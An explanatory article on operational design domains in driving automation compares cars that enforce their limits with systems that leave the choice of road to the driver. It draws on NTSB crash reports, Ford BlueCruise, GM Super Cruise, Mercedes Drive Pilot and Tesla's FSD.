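# Operational design domains: who decides when a car's automation may be switched on

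## Operational design domains and who decides when automation switches on

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers designed a driving automation system to handle, such as the type of road, location, speed, weather and light. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International (2021). It sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (anywhere a typical human could drive). NHTSA (2022), the US vehicle safety regulator, used the same definition of an ODD when it demanded records from Tesla in a defect investigation. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that J3016 remains the most widely used classification but that its terms do not match what drivers and other users understand or need.

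Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), but manufacturers differ on whether the system enforces it. Some build in a system-enforced limit, so the automation will not switch on outside the ODD, or outside a stated part of it, and returns control to the driver if the car leaves the ODD while the automation is running. Others use driver-determined engagement, describing the intended conditions in the owner's manual and letting the driver choose where to use the system as long as a few basic working conditions hold, such as visible lane lines.

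### What goes into an ODD

Six attributes come up repeatedly. Most of the examples below come from SAE International, but the weather example comes from ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for vehicle development.

- Road type: a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, for use only on freeways with fully controlled access.
- Place: a driverless truck that collects parts at one sea port and takes them by a fixed route to a warehouse 30 miles away.
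- Speed: a driverless vehicle on a military base that never exceeds 25 mph.
- Weather: a motorway system for dry conditions only.
- Light: the same port truck, which runs only in the daytime.
- Lane markings: a highway system that needs clearly visible lane lines.

A system has one ODD, which can have many attributes, and the system works as designed only when all of them are satisfied. A car on the right freeway at the right speed in a snowstorm is outside an ODD that requires fair weather. Some attributes are much easier to check than others. A road's type rarely changes, so a map can record it, but rain, glare and fog come and go within minutes, so the car has to sense them.

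A system can also keep driving when conditions fall outside its operational design domain only briefly. In one of SAE International's examples, a highway system encounters a short stretch of worn lane lines and continues by following its map or the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for a longer stretch, it prompts the person to take over.

The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). These generally reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can shape them too. An ODD is therefore a design decision rather than a measurement of where the system is safe.

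### Who watches the road

Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for who decides when automation switches on. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car does all the driving within its operational design domain, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. SAE International compares that person to someone who hears a fire alarm and can respond without having watched it. At Level 4 (high automation), the car also brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over, so the person is a passenger.

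These roles describe what each party is supposed to do. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the version of J3016 issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. That driver still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

A higher level of automation does not imply a wider ODD. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their ODD is simple. A Level 3 car for open roads and bad weather would be harder to build.

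SAE International's definitions require a Level 3 or Level 4 system to prevent its own use outside its operational design domain, because there may be nobody watching the road. At Level 2, the same standard makes the driver responsible for determining when engagement is appropriate, but it does not forbid the manufacturer from enforcing limits as well. The dispute over who decides is therefore about Level 2.

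### Design, software and actual use

"Where the system works" can mean the conditions its makers designed it for, the conditions in which the software will engage, or the conditions in which people use it. These can differ considerably, as a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, showed in May 2016. A Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, drove under a semitrailer turning across its path.

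Two US agencies deal with such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates them, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot issue rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, can demand a manufacturer's records, with daily fines for failing to comply, and can require a recall.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes Tesla's "soft" constraints, which were instructions to the driver, from its "hard" constraints, which the software imposed. Tesla wrote in the manual that the steering function was intended for freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. But once cruise control was on, the driver could use the function wherever the software detected lane markings. The driver used Autopilot on two roads that were not limited-access,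 first State Road 24, which had two lanes and no centre divider, and then US-27A, which had a median but also side roads joining it directly.

The car had the information to tell these roads apart. Its software classed State Road 24 as "non-preferred" and capped the speed there at 5 mph over the limit, while it classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. Tesla used road data to limit Autopilot's speed but not to decide whether it could be switched on. Whether the manual's list amounts to an ODD is in dispute, since Tesla later told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems.

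### The two designs as rules

Write $A$ for "the driver asks for the automation", $R$ for "the driver is ready" (belted, and attentive as far as the car can tell) and $s$ for the present situation. Let $D$ be the ODD. A system-enforced limit then engages the automation only if

$$A \ \text{and}\ R \ \text{and}\ s \in D.$$

Driver-determined engagement replaces $D$ with a much larger set $W$, the situations in which the software can function at all:

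$$A \ \text{and}\ R \ \text{and}\ s \in W.$$

In the simplest case, $W$ is "lane lines are visible". Either rule has to hold for as long as the automation is on, not only when the driver presses the button.

The second rule still depends on the ODD, through $A$. The driver is supposed to ask only when the situation lies in $D$, so the driver has to know what $D$ contains and recognise whether the road ahead belongs to it. Under the first rule, that work falls to the engineers who set the boundary and to the maps and sensors that place the car inside or outside it. A stale map or a dirty camera can place the car on the wrong side of the boundary, and a driver who hasn't read the manual can make the same mistake.

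Real products mix the two approaches. The 2016 Autopilot would engage only if the driver's seat belt was latched, and it capped its cruising speed at 45 mph when it could not detect a speed limit. Ford restricts a hands-free Level 2 system to mapped highways, and Mercedes-Benz built tighter limits into a Level 3 system. A manufacturer can also enforce one attribute and leave another to the driver. The most common enforced limit is a geofence, which makes the feature unavailable outside a boundary on a map. A geofence does not account for the weather.

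### One trip under both rules

A hypothetical car has a Level 2 system that its engineers designed for limited-access freeways in clear weather, with good lane lines, at up to 80 mph. The driver covers 30 miles of freeway, then takes an exit ramp onto a two-lane rural road, where fog sets in.

On the freeway, the rules lead to the same result. To enforce the limit, the car needs its position on a map, its speed, a view of the lane lines and some measure of how far its cameras can see, while the driver only needs to know how to switch the system on. Under driver-determined engagement, the car needs a view of the lane lines, and the driver needs to know that the road and weather are suitable, which most people would judge correctly.

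The ramp is difficult for engineers because it runs beside the right-hand lane for its first few hundred feet, where a position error of one lane's width, about 12 feet, would place the car on the wrong road. For the limit to work, the car has to detect the exit early and the driver has to notice the handover. At 65 mph, a ten-second warning must begin about 950 feet before the automated steering switches off. A driver using a Level 2 system should already be watching the road. A Level 3 system would have to keep driving for several seconds after asking the driver to take over, and a Level 4 system would have to stop safely if nobody responded. Under the driver-determined rule, the automation stays on because the lane lines continue. The driver must then know that the system may not slow down enough for the curve, and either switch it off or brake.

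On the rural road, an enforced limit makes the automation unavailable, so the driver steers by hand and doesn't need to know the ODD. If the driver decides when to engage the automation, the display still shows that the system is ready, and the lane paint is fresh. But tractors and trucks can now cross the car's path, and the display may not show this. The driver has to know that the system was designed for roads without cross traffic and recognize that this road isn't one of them. In 2017 the NTSB found that Level 2 systems could not reliably detect crossing vehicles, so at that time safety depended heavily on the driver knowing about this limit.

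When fog cuts visibility to 200 feet, a driver travelling at 55 mph cannot stop within the distance they can see. Even on dry tarmac, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 260 feet. The lane lines just ahead of the bumper are still clearly visible, so automation that checks only for lane lines will stay engaged at that speed. The driver must judge how far the cameras can see, which is hard from behind a windscreen, and slow down or take over.

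This fog makes no difference to the car with the enforced limit, because its automation switched off at the ramp. If the fog were on the freeway instead, the result would depend on which part of the ODD the engineers chose to enforce. A geofence alone would leave the automation running. To hand back control, the car would have to detect that its sensors had lost visibility. The University of York, in its guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, calls for the vehicle to detect when its defined conditions no longer hold, and then return control to a driver or reach a safe state.

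### Trust, overreliance and the trouble with watching

A driver who switches the system on along that rural road is trusting that it can cope, or that there will be time to step in if it cannot. That trust is reasonable if the system deserves it. Overreliance means depending on automation more than its abilities justify. A driver can do this here by using the system in the wrong place, or by using it in the right place without paying attention.

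Experience is a poor way to learn whether the automation can handle a rare hazard. Suppose someone drives a rural road thirty times with the automation on and no truck ever pulls out. The driver has learned that trucks seldom pull out there, but has learned nothing about what the system would do if one did, even though every trip felt like a success.

Drivers also have difficulty watching the automation. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) draws on human-factors research to explain why people do badly at tasks that require passive vigilance. When a system behaves consistently for long periods, its user can grow complacent and fail to respond when it matters. This problem gets worse as the automation improves. If a system needs correcting once in 1,000 miles, a driver who covers 40 miles a day will go 25 days, on average,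 between useful interventions. On the other days, careful watching brings no visible reward, and a glance at the phone usually does no harm.

The Williston driver had Autopilot on for 37 of the 41 minutes of his last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. It gave seven visual warnings and six chimes. A clear line of sight would have given him up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck, but he neither braked nor steered. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing him to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's own guidance. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive, so the case is stronger evidence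 of a pattern of overreliance than of what he was thinking.

Manufacturers try to counter this with a driver monitoring system, the part of the car that supplies $R$ in the two rules. The older kind senses small forces on the steering wheel. The NTSB considers it ineffective because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. Other systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. In a NHTSA study that the NTSB cites, drivers stayed more attentive when they were prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven.

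But better monitoring does not supply the missing condition. A driver can watch the rural road with both hands on the wheel, meet the requirements of any driver-monitoring system on the market, and still be wrong about what the car's automation will do when a truck pulls out.

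## The case for cars that refuse to engage outside tested conditions

Supporters of system-enforced limits argue that engineers should decide in advance where a car's automation may run and build those limits into the car, because the engineers who built the automation know whether it can detect a truck pulling out and the driver usually doesn't.

In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, commented on NHTSA's new policy for automated vehicles. It said driving automation systems should "self-enforce" their use within the ODD rather than leave this to users. The NTSB quoted that comment in its 2017 report on the Williston crash and applied it to Level 2. NHTSA had aimed its ODD guidance mainly at Levels 3 to 5, but the NTSB argued that the boundary matters just as much for Level 2 systems because they have more limitations. It gave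 the example of a steering system that cannot detect crossing traffic. The manufacturer can choose limited-access roads as the ODD and design the car so that the system will not switch on anywhere else.

### What drivers know, and what they do anyway

The NTSB wrote in 2017 that designers understand the limits of partial automation but the driving public may not. Owner's manuals do not always explain those limits. The adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At that speed the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking. The manual warns that the system is not for avoiding crashes, but according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating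 in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), it does not mention the 65 mph rule, so a driver could read all of it and still expect the car to slow down. Restricting the system to certain roads would not fix this problem, since cars also stop on freeways, but drivers can hardly judge limits that the manufacturer has not told them about.

Drivers' ignorance of a system's limits is only part of the problem. The Williston driver's manual specified the kind of road the system was meant for, and the NTSB could say only that he either did not know of this guidance or did not heed it. In 2017 the agency took his pattern of use as a sign that he did not understand the system's limitations. By 2026, however, it wrote that unfamiliarity with what the system could do had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the later one is right, better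 explanations would have done little to help these drivers.

The case for enforcement survives either way, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a share $u$ of drivers do not know that a certain road is outside the ODD and use the system there, and that a share $m$ of the drivers who do know use it there anyway. The share of all drivers who use it on the wrong road is then

$$u + (1-u)\,m.$$

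With invented values of 40 percent for $u$ and 10 percent for $m$, the expression comes to 46 percent. A perfect manual that everybody read would bring $u$ to zero, but the total would still be 10 percent. An enforced limit replaces the expression with the rate at which the car mistakes its location, which engineers can measure and reduce.

There is some evidence that instructions fail even when drivers get constant reminders. In a study of everyday driving cited in the NTSB's 2026 report, people using Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel got a first warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. That figure concerns hand position, not choice of road, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

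### What the car can already detect

A car can restrict its automation to the types of road it was tested on only if it can tell one road from another, which Autopilot could already do in 2016. The NTSB found that it used satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs. After the Williston crash, Tesla changed the software so that the type of road also affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. The type of road did not affect whether Autopilot would engage.

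In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) wrote that Level 2 systems of the time could assess a car's location and the type of road, and determine whether the road suited their ODD. It made no such claim about the weather.

The NTSB also had reason to think that if a driver used the automation on a road with side turnings, nothing else in the car would prevent a collision with a truck or tractor crossing ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant to brake when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not responded enough. After Williston, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none reported that the AEB in its cars through model year 2016 was designed to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path.

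The NTSB concluded that the risk of misuse would remain until systems could operate only in the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that six manufacturers build in such restrictions and that NHTSA develop a way to verify them.

The recommendation leaves a gap because the manufacturer would enforce an ODD that it also defines. A company could comply by declaring that it had designed its system for every road with lane lines, and the car would then engage wherever it did before. Enforcement protects people only if someone has set the ODD's limits honestly, based on tests, and the 2017 argument includes little about who would check that.

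### How BlueCruise decides

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with two modes, one hands-free and one that requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The NTSB describes in detail how the version in the 2022 Mach-E works. Hands-free driving depends on a series of checks:

1. The car compares its satellite position with a detailed map from an outside supplier, to establish that it is on what Ford calls a Blue Zone road. These are limited-access highways with entrance and exit ramps, and Ford includes only stretches that meet its criteria for lane width and for how tightly the road curves.
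2. The forward camera has to find lane markings on both sides, and the car has to be centred between them.
3. The speed must be no higher than 80 mph.
4. A camera on the steering column has to find the driver looking at the road ahead. To start the system, the driver must also be applying some force to the steering wheel.
5. If everything passes, BlueCruise engages, the display shows the hands-free icon and the driver may let go.
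6. The checks on the road, the lane, the speed and the driver's gaze continue for as long as the hands-free mode is on. Only the check for hands lapses.
7. When the hands-free conditions no longer hold but the basic ones do, the car changes to hands-required mode and tells the driver to take the wheel. This also happens if the driver accelerates past 80 mph.

If the driver looks away for five seconds, the gaze check triggers a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes, either to about 6 mph or, if it cannot detect the lane lines, to a complete stop. The handover at the edge of the hands-free zone is gentler. In data from one Mach-E, the system changed to hands-required mode twice within about ten minutes and detected the driver's hands within two seconds each time.

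BlueCruise never relies on the driver's judgment of the road, so in this respect Ford built what the IIHS had asked for. The NTSB called the restriction beneficial for the same reason.

However, the restriction applies only to hands-free driving. In hands-required mode, BlueCruise has no limit on road type and will cruise at up to 113 mph. It still needs visible lane lines and lanes that are wide and straight enough, but a Mach-E could keep steering on the rural road in the earlier example. Where hands-free driving ends, the driver must put their hands back on the wheel, but the automation may stay on. The NTSB warned that this could let drivers use the system in "more challenging and potentially unsuitable conditions", and called the 113 mph ceiling clearly excessive because it is well beyond what the car's emergency braking can handle.

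Even inside the Blue Zone, a map does not reliably show temporary conditions. Closed or narrowed lanes typically switch off hands-free driving, but roadworks alone or a lower speed limit alone does not.

### How Super Cruise decides

Super Cruise, which General Motors launched in 2017, is also a Level 2 system and depends even more heavily on its map. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) explains that survey vehicles first record the road in three dimensions with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The customer's car then compares what its sensors detect with that record to work out which lane it is in. That helps at exit ramps like the one in the earlier example. When Super Cruise is unavailable, one message the driver may see is "Driving in Exit Lane".

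That message is one of 15 possible explanations in the first version, according to GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation*, a bulletin for the company's technicians. Others include "No Road Information" and "Looking Away from Road for Too Long". The driver presses the Super Cruise button to find out why the system has refused to engage or switched off. This small feature answers a fair complaint about enforced limits, that owners can't learn why the system won't work if the car gives no explanation.

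A light bar on the steering wheel turns green when the driver may let go. According to GMC's *How to Use Super Cruise*, a flashing green bar means the driver may not be paying attention. If it flashes red, with beeps or pulses in the seat, the driver must steer at once, and the car starts to coast. If the driver still doesn't respond, a voice tells them to take over, and the car gradually brakes to a stop in its lane. An adviser then contacts the driver, and Super Cruise stays off until someone restarts the car. A car stopped in a live traffic lane is itself a hazard, so this is a last resort and not a safe way to leave the ODD.

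Super Cruise's red warning ends as soon as the car detects hands on two of the steering wheel's sensing areas, according to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*. Turning the wheel or pressing a pedal also ends the warning, but GM made those actions harder to register so that a pothole or a knocked pedal is not mistaken for a driver taking over.

An engagement check can cover the state of the car as well as the state of the road. On some vehicles, GM's Super Cruise turns emergency braking and several collision warnings back on if the driver has switched them off. BlueCruise in the Mach-E, by contrast, runs whether or not emergency braking is on.

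For years Super Cruise stopped steering at the edge of its map. On some 2026 and 2027 models, GM now offers Hands-On Steering Assist, which keeps the car centred on most roads with visible lane markings as long as the driver holds the wheel. GM's arrangement is now much like Ford's, with hands-free driving restricted to mapped roads and hands-on steering assistance allowed far more widely.

### Level 3, where the boundary decides who is driving

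At Level 3, the car hands the driving over to the person at the edge of its ODD, so regulators have had to specify how the car must behave there. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, set the first international requirements. It originally covered lane keeping at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed automatic lane changes. The driver must be seated and belted, and the car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. After requesting a handover, the car must keep driving while it waits for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but except in a severe failure it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to do so.

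Those ten seconds limit how large the ODD can be. In that time a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 at 130 km/h, and it must still be able to drive safely over that distance after detecting that it is about to leave its ODD or has just left it. This is easy at the end of an approved stretch of motorway, which the map shows miles ahead, but harder in a sudden downpour. The manufacturer therefore has to leave a margin by setting the ODD narrower than the conditions the car can actually handle, which is one reason the first Level 3 domains were so small.

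Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot had one of those small domains. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, a Czech report of November 2026, in December 2021 Mercedes became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements, and it put the system on sale in Germany in May 2022. Drive Pilot worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and queues. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h (59 mph). The faster version worked in regular traffic but only in Germany, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz upgrades ADAS for the 2026 S-Class*.

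The American version of Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked at speeds of up to 40 mph. It ran only on specific stretches of highway in California and Nevada, and only in clear daylight, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It also needed another vehicle to follow, and the driver had ten seconds to take over, according to EVMagz. It could not be used in rain, and Mercedes put a moisture sensor in the wheel well so that the car could detect a wet road. Drive Pilot is therefore a rare example of a system for private buyers that enforced limits on weather and light as well as on place and speed.

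### How driverless services add a place or a condition

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its operator has to be confident about a street before the car carries passengers there. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several US cities, extends its service in stages. People first drive its cars around a new area to map it. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist behind the wheel, while engineers test difficult situations in simulation. Next, the cars carry only employees, with nobody at the wheel. Finally, Waymo offers rides to the public, often in a small zone that it enlarges later. It follows the same process for new driving conditions. Waymo was already carrying the public on ordinary streets in Phoenix when it began driverless freeway trips there for employees in January 2024. It did not open freeways to the public until November 2025.

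GM is following a similar order with a system that will let drivers look away from the road. It plans to launch the system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. The company tests on closed courses and in simulation, and in March 2026 it began supervised testing on limited-access highways in California and Michigan. GM (2026) says that more than 200 development vehicles will gradually join the tests, each with a trained driver ready to take over.

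A company has evidence about how its car behaves in the conditions where it was tested, but much less, and possibly none, about how it behaves elsewhere. Refusing to engage outside the tested conditions is justified because nobody has yet shown that the car would cope there, even if nobody believes that it would fail.

### What narrow domains cost, and who uses them

Critics reply that a careful domain can be so expensive to build and so rarely available that hardly anyone benefits. Drive Pilot is their best example. All its conditions had to hold at once, and conditions multiply. Take a hypothetical commuter who spends 30 percent of the journey on approved highways. If traffic there is slow enough 40 percent of the time, the weather is dry 80 percent of the time and it is light 75 percent of the time, and if these are independent of each other, the system is available for

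$$0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \approx 7\%$$

of the journey, or about four minutes in an hour. American customers bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year for the service.

In 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs. It had also lost its lidar supplier, Luminar, which declared bankruptcy. When the decision became known in January, Dnistran described the system as temporarily scrapped in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. In November, the company's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Mercedes had been too early. "You have to work on what the customer really wants," he said in Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

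Other carmakers have reached the same conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its eyes-off system, Personal Pilot, from the updated 7 Series, and that its research chief, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive program in 2025 because of the cost, the complexity of validating it and limited customer interest. S&P Global judges that early Level 3 systems work technically. Their commercial failure does not show that their safety design failed, but the design can protect people only if customers buy it.

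Mercedes may bring back Level 3, but reports conflict. Motor1 reports that the company intends to skip it and go straight to Level 4, some time after 2030. However, Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were working on a future Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, and Georges Massing, the company's head of driver assistance, said in June that it was not giving up on Level 3, according to Auto.cz. No launch date has emerged. The higher speed would address the most obvious complaint about Drive Pilot, that it worked in traffic jams but not on the open motorway.

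The objection is weaker against hands-free Level 2 systems, because their domains are no longer narrow. According to *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (Shepardson, 2026), Ford's BlueCruise works on 97 percent of the US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals. Ford says that people in 17 countries have covered more than 500 million miles with it. GM's Super Cruise covered only limited-access freeways at first. GM planned for it to cover more than 200,000 miles of road in the US and Canada by the end of 2019, and its Chevrolet brand now gives a figure of more than 630,000 miles across North America.

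GM also reports that its customers had driven a billion miles hands-free by April 2026, nearly half of them in the previous twelve months, and that over half of Super Cruise drivers use it every week. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they are not entirely consistent. GM says that drivers spend about 24 minutes hands-free on each trip when they use the system, but its totals for the year, 7.1 million hours over 28.7 million trips, average 15 minutes per trip.

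Use of Super Cruise per car is more modest. Half a billion miles a year among nearly 750,000 vehicles is about 670 miles each, or perhaps 840 allowing for the fleet's growth during the year. A typical American car covers more than 10,000 miles a year, so Super Cruise does well under a tenth of the driving in the cars that have it. When the three prepaid years run out, most owners decide they can do without it. The 30 to 40 percent who pay to keep it still make it a respectable business, and far more of one than Drive Pilot was.

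Mapping costs money for as long as the service runs, because roads change. The full title of ABI Research's *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage* calls such mapping approaches "unscalable". The analysts note that GM once planned a far more ambitious system, meant to handle 95 percent of driving tasks and work in cities, before it turned to expanding Super Cruise step by step. In February 2024, GM announced a target of 750,000 miles for Super Cruise coverage. The US alone has about four million miles of public road, and the uncovered roads are mostly local streets and country roads, where a detailed map serves the fewest cars per mile.

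A less obvious drawback is that a company has a reason to widen the limits, because doing so makes its system more useful. GM has done this repeatedly. In 2019 it added divided highways with some intersections, which a spokesman told Consumer Reports it did because it was confident in its maps, its technology and its monitoring of drivers. Later it added highways with no divider at all. Yet the NTSB's original example of a sensible ODD was a limited-access road, because nothing crosses it. According to GMC's *About Super Cruise*, the car now uses its map to alert the driver to take control before stop signs, traffic lights, railway crossings and similar places. These alerts are a real safeguard, and Autopilot had nothing like them in 2016. But the driver still has to do more than on a road without crossings, so the enforced limit gives less protection.

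Finally, control passes between car and driver at every boundary, and each handover can cause confusion. Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with Level 2 systems, including one for hands-free driving at up to 85 mph on designated divided highways. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reviewer who tried it near San Francisco in November 2026 reported frequent, sudden demands to take the wheel when little was happening on the road. He also struggled in bright sunlight to see the colour change indicating that he could let go. This was one test drive in a car that Mercedes had not yet released, but a driver who gets many pointless requests may respond more slowly to a necessary one.

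The hands-free system is due in Germany by the end of 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Mercedes-Benz MB.DRIVE*. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that selected California owners will get early access in December and all other US owners will get the system in spring 2027. Mercedes still limits hands-free driving to mapped areas. Outside them, the companion system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, will steer through city intersections, make turns and respond to traffic lights, none of which Drive Pilot did. Mercedes can offer this much larger domain because the driver must watch the road again.

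## The case for leaving the choice of road and conditions to the driver

Tesla argues that Autopilot needs no limits on which roads it can be used on, because the driver is watching. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to enforce their systems' limits, and all but Tesla replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla explained its position during the investigation of another death, in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, when Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane on a freeway and towards the end of a concrete barrier. It told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that drivers can safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads as long as they stay attentive and ready to take control.

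Tesla's own manual described Autopilot more narrowly, as a system for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. It advised against using Autopilot on city streets, on winding roads with sharp curves or in bad weather with poor visibility. The manual and the statement to the NTSB are compatible only if the manual's list is advice that the driver may overrule. Under SAE International's standard, Tesla could fairly say that it has no duty to enforce Autopilot's limits, but not that Autopilot has no limits.

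### Why a driver might choose better than a map

Tesla's defenders can add to the reason it gave the NTSB, starting with the driver's responsibility. Police and courts hold the driver responsible for how a Level 2 car behaves, and carmakers have for decades let drivers decide where and when to use ordinary cruise control, even in a snowstorm. On this view, a Level 2 system is another tool, and a manufacturer needs a special reason to take that decision away from the driver.

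Drivers also see things that a map lacks, such as a flooded lane or a crowd leaving a stadium. Under an enforced limit, they can still act on this knowledge by leaving the automation off. Their knowledge is therefore an argument against the limit only where it blocks the automation by mistake, for example on a new freeway that the map does not yet include.

A stronger point is that assistance may do the most good on ordinary roads, where a geofence blocks its use. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, slows for a car backing out of a driveway and stops at traffic lights. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that owners were using it for routine driving on crowded city streets and neighbourhood roads as well as freeways.

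Whether wider use helps depends on how often drivers watch. Suppose that people driving a certain road by hand crash at a rate $r_0$ per million miles. With the automation on, the rate is $r_w$ while the driver is watching and $r_n$ while the driver is not. If drivers watch for a share $p$ of the miles, the automation reduces crashes on that road when

$$p\,r_w + (1-p)\,r_n < r_0.$$

In an invented example, the crash rate is 2 for driving by hand, 1 for automation with a watching driver and 6 for automation with an inattentive one. Automation then lowers the overall crash rate only if drivers watch for more than 80 percent of the miles they drive with it on. If better software cuts the rate for inattentive drivers to 3, they need to watch for more than half. A manufacturer that geofences its automation is betting that it would not lower the crash rate on roads outside the geofence, while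 Tesla is betting that it would do so everywhere. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives Tesla's published crash rates, which do not separate watching drivers from inattentive ones.

Wide use also produces data. A company whose system runs only on mapped freeways learns little about how it would handle a village crossroads. Tesla trained the navigation in version 15 of FSD partly on the routes its customers prefer, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). A car can record a crossroads while a person drives through it, but only automated driving reveals the mistakes the system makes there. If customers find those mistakes, they and the people around them bear the risk.

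Finally, a hard boundary may lead drivers to think that everything inside it is safe. The Mountain View crash supports this worry. It happened on a freeway with a median barrier. A geofence based on road type would have included that freeway, even though its lane markings had faded and it had exits on both sides. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. This argument is difficult for Tesla to make, because permission to use a system on every road may give drivers the same false assurance about every road.

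### Full Self-Driving and what became of Autopilot

Tesla is dropping Autopilot, the system that the NTSB criticised, from its range. In January 2026, it stopped including Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, in new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Those cars come with adaptive cruise control, but buyers must pay $99 a month for FSD to get automated steering.

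Reports disagree about why Tesla made the change. Tech Times' *Tesla Autopilot Phase Out* (2026) attributes it to a California ruling, while Electrek points to falling sales and a push for subscriptions. According to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the department found in December 2025 that Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided a suspension by dropping "Autopilot" in California. It could have dropped the name and kept the steering function, so the commercial explanation fits better. Autosteer remains available in some markets, and Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, a manual page from mid-2026, lists it among the company's "Self-Driving" features.

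The terms for FSD are much broader than Autopilot's were. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's US owner's manual as of May 2026, tells drivers they can use the system "on any type of roadway, including residential and city streets". They can start it from a parking space or at any speed below 85 mph. It then follows a route through junctions and roundabouts, changes lanes and parks at the end. Tesla still describes Autosteer as a feature for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings.

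Tesla has therefore made its manual match its software by widening the conditions of use the manual allows. In the notation used earlier, $D$ has grown until it nearly fills $W$, at least for road type, and a driver can no longer choose a type of road outside the stated ODD. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation left room for this because it let the manufacturer define the limits it would enforce. Tesla has more justification for a wide definition than it had in 2016, because it built FSD to handle crossings and traffic lights, but the definition is still the company's own statement about its product.

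Tesla used to advise against using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in bad weather, but now gives a warning instead. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* cautions that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, and leaves the driver to decide what to do. Tesla treats unfamiliar countries similarly. It acknowledges that roads and driving habits differ between countries and that FSD must adapt to them over time, and it asks drivers in newly added countries to be "extra attentive and overly cautious".

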